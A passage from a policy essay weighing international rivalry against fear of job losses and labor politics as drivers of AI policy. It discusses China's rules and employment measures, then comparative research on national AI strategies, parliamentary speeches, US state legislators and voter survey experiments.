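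The rest of the plan is mostly about using AI. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, aisafetychina (2026) reviewed all 30 mentions of AI and found a shift from treating it as frontier research, as the previous plan did, to deploying it productively. Much of the plan's wording on AI repeats AI Plus. The government promised only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, which a country racing to AGI would need most. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS also expects big bets on robots and brain-computer interfaces, and warns that the enthusiasm doesn't guarantee success.

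Those who think the race is real have evidence too. In *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025), Brandon Kirk Williams describes a contest for control over AI, a technology with both civilian and military uses, and says DeepSeek's success moved the contest to a new stage. According to the defense publisher Janes, the Five-Year Plan prioritizes the army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with AI and autonomous weapons. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stresses the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" to develop key technologies. It quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who says that five years ago Chinese policymakers mainly wanted not to be "too far behind the US."

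Chinese companies may also be racing when their government is not. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the company's primary objective.

I think the Chinese government mainly wants to spread AI applications, since the documents that direct money and promotions are mostly about that. Public documents can't rule out a secret AGI program, though, and the government could change course quickly because the same chips, engineers and models can be used for either aim. The evidence undermines the claim that Beijing has bet everything on reaching AGI first, but not the claim that China is a serious competitor in AI, including in weapons.

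### Rules for chatbots

China adopted what Carnegie Endowment (2023) called some of the world's first binding national rules on AI. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those on deepfakes in January 2023, and those on generative AI in August 2023.

The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), which Singer co-wrote, argues that Beijing relaxes its control over AI when it thinks China is behind and tightens it when it thinks China is strong. From 2017 to early 2020, China was catching up, and the government subsidized AI and hardly regulated it. By 2021, China led the world in facial recognition and its economy was growing fast, and the government cracked down on technology companies. It became more lenient after ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind.

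China loosened its generative AI rules within a few months of drafting them. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which no developer could have done. Scholars published objections and Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version in July only required developers to take effective measures to improve the quality of their data. It also exempted companies and researchers that don't offer their systems to the Chinese public, so a factory could use its own model without going through the regulator.

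Providers must still complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launching services that could influence public opinion. The technical standard for the assessment, from early 2024, lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values." Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. The last requirement limits censorship to keep the models useful. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

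China introduced compulsory checks before release when it was behind in AI, and its developers still narrowed the gap. This contradicts the simple claim that a country in a race cannot regulate without falling behind. The checks did cause delays. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until August 31, more than five months later. By comparison, Trump canceled his order in May 2026 over a voluntary review of at most 90 days. We can't know how much faster Chinese developers would have moved without the rules, and chip shortages may have delayed some of them more than the rules did.

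China's AI rules also differ from the ones Americans argue about. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that Chinese companies face more regulation than their foreign competitors, but quotes Singer's view that this regulation focuses on controlling information and protecting data. California's SB 53, by contrast, makes developers plan for models that escape human control or cause mass deaths. The Five-Year Plan names only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as specific risks. A ruling party that fears criticism would want control over chatbots whatever the United States did, so the rules are weak evidence of whether Beijing would make sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe.

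Rivalry seems to have affected how strict China's AI rules were, but not whether it had any. Even the effect on strictness is hard to separate from that of the economy. Confidence in Chinese technology and economic growth were both high in 2021 and both low in 2023, when youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June. According to Carnegie, the two have diverged only since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, when confidence recovered and the economy did not. If Beijing's confidence relative to its rival matters more, its rules should have tightened since then, and if the economy matters more, they should have stayed loose.

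The results so far are mixed. Besides the labelling rules, the regulator published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025. A comprehensive AI law has been expected since 2023, but in March 2026 aisafetychina saw no sign that one was imminent. In May the State Council said it was working on "comprehensive legislation" (Zhang, 2026, *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify*). A strict law passed while the economy is weak would support Carnegie's theory.

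### Jobs and the fear of unrest

Chinese workers have no independent unions and cannot vote the government out, but the Communist Party fears mass unemployment because it could lead to protests. In its employment plan for 2026 to 2030, the State Council calls avoiding large-scale unemployment the "bottom line" and says employment affects the country's long-term stability.

This fear can give Chinese workers some of the influence that unions give workers elsewhere. Unions can make job losses politically damaging by striking or mobilizing voters. Chinese workers can do so by protesting in the streets, which gives officials a reason to act before protests start. Officials remember the late-2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, which, according to Carnegie, made economic recovery more urgent. But because nobody negotiates for the workers, the government decides what they receive and can take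 it back.

Fear of unrest can also push the government toward AI. If leaders believe that AI will create growth and new kinds of jobs, slowing it down looks dangerous too. Singer thinks there are real dangers in both slowing AI and adopting it, since each percentage point of growth from AI could bring more social disruption, especially for graduates whose skills lose value.

The State Council's employment plan, published in June 2026, reflects this ambivalence. Caixin Global's *China's New Jobs Plan Zeros In on AI, Youth Employment* (2026) reports that the plan attributes unemployment mainly to a mismatch between workers' skills and employers' needs. That diagnosis favors training workers over slowing AI adoption. According to Reuters' *China issues five year employment plan, vows to keep job market stable*, the government will also protect jobs in labor-intensive sectors such as textiles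 and construction. The plan sets a ceiling on urban unemployment (*15th 5-year plan for employment priority strategy*) but, unlike the previous plan, no target for new urban jobs by 2030. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national* notes that the promised system for monitoring AI's effect on jobs doesn't exist yet.

#### Courts and layoffs

Courts have given workers more concrete help. Chinese law lets an employer dismiss someone with ordinary severance pay if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. Employers argued that AI was such a change, but a Hangzhou court disagreed in the case of an employee who checked the output of AI models. The company had said AI could do the work, offered the employee another job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed the employee for refusing it.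 The judges treated adopting AI as the company's own choice, unlike an outside event such as a forced relocation. Darth Sahara reported the ruling for Russian readers under a headline saying a court had banned such dismissals.

That overstates what the court did. Severance is normally one month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it, although the worker can ask for the job back instead. Someone who earned 20,000 yuan a month for six years would get 240,000 yuan instead of 120,000. If AI does the work almost for free, the company recovers the extra 120,000 yuan in about six months of saved wages. Chinese law also lists major technological innovation as a ground for laying off 20 or more people at once, provided the company consults its staff and reports to the labor authorities. Companies can also replace workers with AI by hiring fewer people.

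Millions of workers don't have an employment contract. The Next Web puts flexible employment, which includes delivery riders and other gig workers, at around 320 million people this year. According to *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026), workers remain vulnerable because top leaders are pushing AI adoption while the economy is sluggish.

#### Robotaxis in Wuhan

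Taxi drivers in Wuhan had less success than the employee in Hangzhou. In the summer of 2024, a taxi company there asked the authorities to restrict Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service, saying it was taking work from people at the bottom of society. Apollo Go rides started at as little as 4 yuan, compared with about 18 yuan for a taxi with a driver. The dispute spread online in China, which has nearly 7 million licensed ride-hailing drivers.

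Wuhan let the service continue, and the drivers had no equivalent of the Teamsters to sponsor a bill. Baidu reported about 3.1 million fully driverless rides across all its cities in the third quarter of 2025. The competitiveness explanation predicts Wuhan's decision, but Wuhan is also a car-making city that wants to attract the driverless industry, and rivalry between Chinese cities may have mattered more to its officials than rivalry with America.

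#### The October guidelines

On October 23, 2026 the government published its first policy document devoted to AI and employment. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) counts 18 tasks, and most of them concern training, job creation and better employment services. The full text from the State Council's General Office also contains some limits on adoption:

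- Officials should promote AI first in dangerous jobs and those with too few workers, and be cautious about its scope and pace in labor-intensive industries.
- Companies are encouraged to warn affected workers in advance, help them move to other jobs and try out an "unemployment buffer period."
- Where an AI project needs market approval and could cause heavy job losses, officials must assess the employment risk as part of the review.

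The assessment is the most important of these measures because it applies while the government can still refuse a project. Robotaxis are an obvious candidate for assessment because they need permits. The document doesn't say that a bad assessment would stop a project, only that officials should arrange support for the workers. Hunan province had included similar assessments in its AI Plus plan in October 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document*.

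In August 2025, AI Plus included a few lines on AI's effect on jobs. Fourteen months later, China had a separate document on the subject, and the change is hard to attribute to anything the United States did. Chinese economists had been pressing for it. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued in 2025 that AI may create fewer jobs than it destroys, and create them later, and that policy should discourage innovation whose main purpose is to replace people. In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wei Qijia, a researcher at a center under the NDRC, suggests regulating job losses that bring no corresponding benefit to society.

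Hiring had not collapsed when the government acted. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) links to official figures of 10.52 million new urban jobs in the first nine months of the year. That total doesn't subtract the jobs that companies cut, so it could be high even while many people lose work. Still, the timing suggests that officials were responding more to the fear of job losses than to losses they had already seen.

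### Rivalry and unrest compared

In China the labor explanation has to mean fear of unrest.

| Decision | Competitiveness explanation predicts | Labor explanation predicts | What happened | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | No rules, or light ones | Nothing clear | Binding rules, much softer than the draft | Hardly, though rivalry may explain the softening |
| Robotaxis in Wuhan, 2024 | Let them expand | Restrict them | They expanded | Somewhat, for competitiveness |
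| AI Plus, 2025 | Spread AI quickly | Spread it where it creates jobs, slow it elsewhere | High targets and a short passage on jobs | Hardly, since growth and ageing predict the same |
| Court rulings on dismissals, 2025–2026 | Let employers replace workers cheaply | Make it costly | Higher compensation | Somewhat, for labor |
| Guidelines on AI and jobs, 2026 | No limits on adoption | Limits where many jobs are at risk | Caution and risk assessments, mostly without penalties | Somewhat, for labor |

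The measures that protect workers are real but require little sacrifice, like the offshoring laws that American states passed in 2004. None has visibly slowed AI Plus. Stronger evidence that fear of unrest can override rivalry would be a city refusing a robotaxi permit, or a ministry delaying AI in call centers, because of an employment assessment. The guidelines were only six weeks old in early December, and I expect refusals to be rare while the economy is weak and local officials compete for investment. A wave of protests by drivers or graduates would make refusals much more likely.

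## Strategies, speeches and votes across many governments

Most of the decisions on ports, trucks, chatbots and chips had several plausible causes, and officials rarely revealed which one was decisive. Comparing many governments can help. If the competitiveness argument drives policy, governments and legislators that rely on it should choose differently from those that don't. These comparisons draw on national AI strategies, parliamentary speeches and the behavior of American state legislators.

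### National AI strategies

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and governing AI. Canada published the first in 2017, and 95 countries had one by the end of 2025.

*Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?* (Ulnicane, 2022) examines 49 early documents from the European Union and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018, including some from think tanks, consultancies and international organizations. Many presented AI as a source of economic growth and competitiveness, and many as a way to solve social problems such as disease and climate change. The documents often put the two purposes side by side and hardly discussed whether they might conflict.

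Fear of falling behind was part of the economic case. The European Commission warned in 2018 that European industry "cannot miss the train." Most discussions of regulation treated it as a possible threat to competitiveness. The Commission was the main exception. It expected solid ethical rules to set Europe apart from its competitors, and it later defended the AI Act on the same grounds.

This kind of argument is much older than AI. Ulnicane recalls that people in twentieth-century Britain thought their country was behind Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan in technology. American governments invested heavily after Soviet successes in space in the 1950s, and again in the 1980s, when Japan seemed to be winning. European technology programs grew out of worries about a gap with the United States, then with Japan and more recently with China. Governments have made this argument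 about one technology after another, so finding it in their AI documents reveals little about AI in particular.

Faveri and Bhasin (2026) cover many more countries in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched for strategies worldwide, kept the 74 they could obtain in English, and recorded which goals, methods and principles each contained. Fifty-nine of the 74 include the goal of becoming a leader in AI. Support for research appears in 71 and ethical use in 68. Only 23 include human rights among their goals, 15 include national security, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation.

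A goal that 80 percent of strategies share can't explain much of why governments choose different policies. Suppose that 29 strategies focus on legislation, the most that "fewer than 30" allows, and that wanting to lead discourages this focus as strongly as the totals permit. All 15 strategies without the leadership goal would then focus on legislation, but so would 14 of the 59 that have it, making up almost half of the legislation-focused group. The real overlap is probably larger, since many EU governments want both leadership and legislation.

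The leadership goal is also vaguer than the competitiveness argument. Kenya's 2025 strategy aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub, which doesn't imply that Kenya would be in danger if Nigeria became the leading hub first. Few strategies include national security, which is closer to the US government's concern, although some governments address it in separate defense plans.

Competition could still have raised support for AI everywhere, but a comparison between countries would miss the effect of a pressure that every government feels. Milner and Solstad's finding about two centuries of technology concerned a shared pressure of this kind. Competition might explain why so many governments wrote AI strategies within a few years, though they may also have copied one another.

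#### Do governments fall into blocs?

Antoine and Chalmers (2026), in *How countries write their AI futures*, compared the latest main AI strategy from each of 56 countries and found that the countries fell into four clusters. These don't match the three models commentators often describe: an American one that favors innovation, a European one that favors regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. They scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The method doesn't rely on keywords, so two strategies can score alike while using different vocabulary.

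| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth, with climate and data | United States, Britain, Australia, Austria, Denmark, Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil |
| Balanced, leaning to ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced, leaning to the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia |
| Little on any theme | Finland, United Arab Emirates, Jamaica, Malawi |

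China shares a cluster with India and Japan, two countries that regard it as a strategic rival. Rivals evidently don't write opposite plans, and one would expect similar plans if each is trying to keep up with the others. The mapping can't test that idea because rivalry isn't one of its eight themes. One of its two summary measures also places ethics and regulation at one end of a scale and growth and innovation at the other, which builds in a trade-off that the European Commission long denied.

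The clusters are a poor guide to what governments later do. The French and German strategies lean toward ethics and regulation, but in 2023 both governments joined Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models, and in 2025 they asked for a delay to the AI Act. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Sweden wrote strategies resembling the American one, but the AI Act binds them just as it binds France. A country's position also depends on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers used the Trump administration's 2025 action plan, and they say the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on the map.

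Other comparisons also find that governments differ more in their methods than in their aims. *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster, 2022) found considerable variation in how 22 countries and the EU approach governing AI. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, concludes that studies of strategies are informative about ambitions, but that assessing implementation requires further evidence.

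### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Speeches in parliament are closer to decisions, because most of the speakers also vote. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, given between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and much of Europe, but not China or South Korea. The study is about AI and work, so it is much more relevant to adoption policy and worker protection than to the safety of frontier models.

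Chueri and Törnberg first used dictionaries in many languages to find speeches that might concern AI or automation, which yielded 19,411. They kept the search broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify each speech, in its original language, by whether it linked AI to work. That left 5,317 speeches, of which 3,076 made the link directly, for example by discussing wages or dismissals.

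The model also labeled how each speaker described AI's effect on work, as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what response the speaker wanted. There were four possible responses:

- Enablement and investment, such as infrastructure or help for companies that adopt AI.
- Regulation and restriction, such as limits on surveillance, a say for workers, moratoriums or robot taxes.
- Training, including retraining and AI education.
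- Compensation, such as unemployment insurance, basic income or shorter working hours.

A speech could receive up to two labels of each type. Gemini had to base every label on an explicit claim in the speech, and Chueri and Törnberg did not give it the speaker's party family or their own hypotheses.

To check the labels, the lead human coder read 538 speeches and agreed with the model on relevance in 97.8 percent of them. Because most candidate speeches were irrelevant, two coders guessing at random would often agree as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

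κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The model's kappa for relevance was 0.947, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model did slightly worse on the finer labels, with F1 scores of 0.893 for threat and opportunity and 0.878 for the responses. F1 also runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false and missed labels. When a second person coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, kappa for relevance fell to 0.679, but the score for responses was still 0.828. The labels are therefore good enough for comparing large groups of speeches, though individual labels will sometimes be wrong.

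Enablement and investment made up 55.2 percent of the responses that speakers proposed, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent and compensation 2.3 percent. The order stayed the same when Chueri and Törnberg used only speeches that linked AI directly to work, and when they left out Taiwan and Singapore, whose parliaments discussed the subject most.

Members of parliament still rarely talk about AI in connection with work. The AI search picked up 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 and 1.70 percent in early 2026, and the share of those that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. This means about 1 speech in 520 concerned both AI and work in 2023, and about 1 in 175 in early 2026. Positions could change quickly because the subject is so new, especially if layoffs become more visible.

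#### Parties and governments

Party families gave the topic of AI and work roughly equal attention but described it very differently. Chueri and Törnberg compared the families using a statistical model that allows for differences between countries, individual parties and years.

| Party family | Effect of AI on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine in ten speeches | Regulation and restriction |
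| Greens | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and the radical right | An opportunity in 80 to 86 percent, a threat in about a third | Enablement |

Rivalry doesn't easily explain these differences, because all the parties in a parliament face the same foreign competitors. German conservatives and the radical-left Die Linke, for example, are equally aware of what American and Chinese companies are doing. Most of the gap between parties must come from ideology and their voters' interests.

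The results also fit labor politics only in part. The labor explanation predicts that parties close to unions will try to restrict AI at work, but social democrats, who have the longest ties to unions, on balance want to enable it. The strongest support for restriction comes from the radical left, which seldom leads a government. The radical right did not push for restriction, even though earlier research has repeatedly found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support the radical right. Its speakers stressed national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind, much as the mainstream right did.

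Parties in government were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favor enabling it, while opposition parties leaned toward calling it a threat and favoring regulation. This gap remains after controlling for party family, country and year, but it is smaller than the gap between left and right. Ministers are held responsible for economic growth, so they may worry more about competitors. Opposition parties may also find it easier to promise restrictions they won't have to enforce. Following the same parties as they enter and leave office would help show whether holding power changes what they say.

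#### Where competitiveness fits in

Chueri and Törnberg's definition of "opportunity" includes competitiveness along with productivity, better jobs and modernization, so none of their main labels covers competitiveness alone. To break down each label, they had a computer group short summaries of the speeches by topic. They treated this step as exploratory and kept it out of their main results. Competitiveness and innovation made up 37.8 percent of the content on opportunities, and productivity, new jobs and relief from labor shortages made up another 34.9 percent.

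The competitiveness argument also appears in the content on threats, 14.8 percent of which was about falling behind in the AI economy. A speaker who warns that foreign companies will overtake domestic ones may therefore be counted as seeing AI as a threat to work. Using the opportunity label to measure the competitiveness argument would miss such speeches and include many about office productivity. The 55.2 percent figure for enablement shows that politicians want to promote AI, but not how many want to because of a rival.

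How much a topic is discussed is also a poor guide to whether laws follow. Algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight together made up only 13 percent of the content on regulation, the smallest topic, while copyright and the protection of creative work made up 36.1 percent. Yet the EU's platform work directive and California's recent laws both concern software that manages people. Chueri and Törnberg note that speech doesn't measure enacted policy, which also depends on coalitions, courts, officials, unions and employers.

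### American state legislators

Observational studies like these can't separate the effect of the competitiveness argument from the beliefs of the people who use it, but an experiment can, because the researchers decide who hears the argument. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff report one in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), which they ran with an AI policy think tank. They emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a comparison group received only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic competition or ethics. The researchers then counted who clicked on the material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

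According to the researchers' summary in the Living Library, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Receiving a story raised engagement by 30 percent over the comparison group, and expert information raised it by about as much. The economic and ethical versions drew similar engagement.

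A story about competition drew no more attention from state legislators than one about a wrongful arrest, which is some evidence against the idea that mentioning China is enough to get a proposal through. But state legislators have less responsibility for foreign policy than members of Congress, and the emails went out before ChatGPT made AI a major issue. The 30 percent increase is also relative. If 10 in every 1,000 offices would have clicked without a story, 13 would have clicked with one.

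Engagement is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. A legislator may open an email about China out of curiosity, or in order to argue with it. An email about Williams and an email about China could each get one click but lead to opposite votes on the same bill.

#### What legislators say they want

In December 2021 the same researchers invited the legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that 73 percent of respondents chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over the view that its benefits for innovation are tremendous and its risks easy to handle. Sixty-five percent wanted to start regulating immediately, with no significant difference between the parties.

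The parties disagreed about methods. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and Republicans gave much more weight to the views of private companies. Thirty percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of automating jobs outweighed the benefits, a smaller gap than on police or military AI. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, and those who did probably cared more about AI than their colleagues, so the percentages may overstate how eager legislatures were to act.

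Jacobson and colleagues also followed five AI bills that became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. Votes split along party lines when debate turned to racial bias or when a bill required more than disclosure. In Illinois, a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants that AI would analyze their video interviews passed with support from both parties, but two years later some Republicans voted against requiring employers to report applicants' race. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the divisions to existing conflicts over race and the size of government, which have nothing to do with foreign rivals.

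Idaho's law shows that an industry can resist technology as unions do in the labor explanation. The law required more openness about the algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, played a central role in drafting it, because those companies lose business when courts release people without bail. Comin and Hobijn inferred this kind of resistance from two centuries of data on technology, while in Idaho the threatened companies appeared at the hearing themselves.

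Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, which let them trace how each coalition formed. But if warnings about competitiveness work mainly by stopping bills, this sample leaves out the cases in which they succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that their cases can't show how partisanship prevents laws from passing, and the same limit applies to competitiveness warnings.

#### Votes and laws

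*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024), by Srinivas Parinandi and co-authors, comes closest to studying policy itself. It examines which states adopted AI laws and how individual legislators voted on them. The main result, as Jacobson and colleagues summarize it, is that party and ideology increasingly shaped individual votes, but economic conditions such as unemployment and inflation explained adoption better than whether one party controlled the whole state government. The parties also divided over consumer protection.

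It is hard to tell which explanation accounts for the link with economic conditions. Unemployment could affect AI laws because legislators worry about workers, as the labor explanation says, or because they worry about driving away investment. Parinandi and co-authors measured laws and votes, so their results don't show which arguments legislators heard before voting.

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analyzed all 18 reports published by state AI committees and found that they stressed the benefits of AI more than its risks. Migineishvili and colleagues also cite a finding by Parinandi's team that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The two results cover different sets of states, since 31 had a committee and only 18 had published a report. Interest in AI may also lead legislatures both to set up committees and to pass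 laws. Still, as with national strategies, an enthusiastic official report is weak evidence that a state will not regulate AI.

Local officials mostly favor regulation as well. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed them in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). A majority supported government oversight, including policies on unemployment that AI might cause. Democrats supported regulation more consistently, but Republican support rose to a majority between the two surveys. ChatGPT's release in that period alerted people both to the dangers of AI and to the race to build it. If concern about the race had outweighed concern about the dangers, Republican support for regulation should have fallen. However, these officials have no power over frontier models, so they risk little by supporting limits on them.

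### How to isolate the argument's effect

None of these studies identifies the effect of the competitiveness argument on enacted policy. That would require changing who hears the argument, for reasons unrelated to their views, and then observing what becomes law.

| Evidence | Did chance decide who met the argument? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National strategies | No | Stated goals |
| Speeches in 33 parliaments | No | What politicians say |
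| Schiff and Schiff's emails | Yes | Clicks and webinar attendance |
| Jacobson and colleagues' survey and cases | No | Opinions, and five laws that passed |
| Parinandi and co-authors | No | Laws and votes |

The political scientist Adam Zelizer has come closer to the right design, though on subjects other than AI. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, a Niskanen Center interview, he describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, where he met with about 75 legislators. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly chose four of them for each legislator. Hearing a briefing on a bill made legislators more likely to co-sponsor it, compared with colleagues who hadn't heard one.

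A similar experiment on AI could give some legislators a briefing that uses the competitiveness argument against a bill, and others a briefing of the same length that makes a different argument against it. Comparing the two groups' votes would show whether mentioning a rival has more effect than other criticism of the bill. A trade association could run the experiment without extra lobbying, because it can't brief every legislator and could choose at random whom to visit.

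Measuring the argument's effect on laws is harder than measuring its effect on votes, because one legislator's vote seldom decides a bill. A researcher would have to randomly choose which bills receive the argument, then count how many in each group became law. If one AI bill in ten normally passes and the argument cuts this to one in twenty, the experiment would need about 430 bills in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. American states introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, so this is possible in principle. In practice the experiment would need more bills, because the same legislators vote on many of them.

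Companies would still make the argument about the bills in the comparison group, so the experiment would measure only the effect of hearing it more often. Legislators also talk to each other, so some in the comparison group would hear the briefing secondhand. Both problems would make the argument look less persuasive than it is. Some people would also object to researchers using chance to influence laws that everyone has to live under.

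When researchers can't run an experiment, they can sometimes study an event instead. A rival's sudden advance makes the competitiveness argument more convincing everywhere, but it should matter most to legislators whose states have AI companies to lose. If support for AI safety bills fell from 60 to 50 percent in those states after the advance, and from 58 to 55 percent elsewhere, researchers would attribute 3 points of the larger fall to nationwide changes and the other 7 to the rival's advance. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the advance support would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

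The effect of DeepSeek's R1 on state AI policy is hard to separate from the effect of Trump's return to office, because DeepSeek released the model on the day he took office, January 20, 2025. Newsom's two decisions on frontier AI bills fall on either side of that date, so comparing them would mix the two effects. Comparing states that have AI companies with those that don't would not solve the problem, because politicians in the first group, above all in California, respond to Trump differently from those in other states.

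## How voters respond to the argument

Researchers can test an argument on voters more easily than on legislators, because thousands of them will answer a survey. If the competitiveness argument shapes policy by changing voters' minds, people who hear it should want less regulation than people who don't.

### A test in five EU countries

Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, ran the most direct test. In March and April 2023 they surveyed 3,500 people in each of Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Poland about six policies:

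- Give unions or workers more power over new technology at work.
- Make it harder for firms to adopt technology that reduces pay or jobs.
- Raise taxes and tighten regulation on firms whose software or robots do their workers' tasks.
- Regulate how companies monitor their staff.
- Regulate platforms such as Uber more strongly.
- Raise taxes on large online retailers such as Amazon.

The experiment used a two-by-two design, with four groups that read one argument, the other, both, or neither. Each person stayed in the same group for all six policies.

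| | No economic argument | Economic argument |
|---|---|---|
| No protection argument | The policy alone | The policy could hurt the economy or consumers |
| Protection argument | The policy could protect certain workers or small firms | Both arguments |

The protection argument on union power, for example, was that the policy could help workers whose jobs technology threatens most, such as older and less educated people. The economic argument was that the policy could reduce growth and make the country "less economically competitive compared to other countries."

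The economic argument lowered support for the policies by more than the protection argument raised it. The effects were additive, so people who read both arguments were less supportive than people who read neither. This pattern was very similar in all five countries. Respondents overall still favored more regulation.

Kuo and Gallego presented these results at a conference in October 2023. Their written conclusions rank the effects but don't give their sizes, and the University of Oxford's *Alexander Kuo* page lists no journal article about the experiment. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which argument is stronger than of how many votes either could change.

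The result is also limited evidence about how voters respond to foreign rivals. The economic argument combined growth with competitiveness, so respondents may have reacted only to the prospect of a poorer country. Another group that read only about growth would have separated the two effects. The competitiveness wording also appeared in the arguments about only two of the six policies, those on union power and on technology that reduces pay or jobs. For the other four, the warning was about higher prices or worse service. Kuo and Gallego draw their conclusions about all six policies together, so part of the effect comes from warnings unrelated to other countries.

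The protection argument was also at a disadvantage because the policies on union power and job-cutting technology mention workers. Even people who read no argument could guess whom those policies would help, but they had no such hint about growth or competitiveness. An argument with new information, such as an estimate of how many jobs a policy would save, might have done better.

After studying workplace technology, Gallego and Kuo surveyed people in China, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States about AI regulation between April and August 2024. Their paper, *Preferences over AI Regulation*, tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and ways to control AI without government. All three could change support for regulation, but in most policy areas the argument about costs reduced it the most. This makes the 2023 result more likely to be real, but the survey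 result does not isolate the effect of competitiveness, because the costs of regulation can also include higher prices or lost jobs.

#### Workers at risk

In the 2023 experiment, people in jobs that are easier to automate were no more likely to support the policies, and the protection argument did not clearly work better on them. This does not fit the labor explanation, which assumes that people whose jobs are in danger will demand protection. Whether people felt at risk mattered somewhat more than how easily their jobs could be automated. Wu's finding that exposed workers often turn against trade and immigration also weakens the labor explanation, since people who misidentify the threat won't ask for rules on technology.

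*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier survey in Spain, found that most workers thought new technology at work was good for them. The worried minority wanted the government to slow technological change, but there was little evidence that they wanted more compensation. Politicians may therefore find limits on machines more popular with these workers than the retraining programs governments usually offer.

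### Warnings about job losses

A larger experiment seems to contradict Kuo and Gallego's. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictional politician's statement about automation and AI, and a control group read no statement.

The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to keep the country at the cutting edge. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and combined both sets of predictions and promises.

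In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The researchers also asked people to write down their reasons and used a language model to classify them. The table gives the change from the control group in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

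Hearing both sides reduced support for regulation in Kuo and Gallego's experiment but raised demand for intervention in this one.

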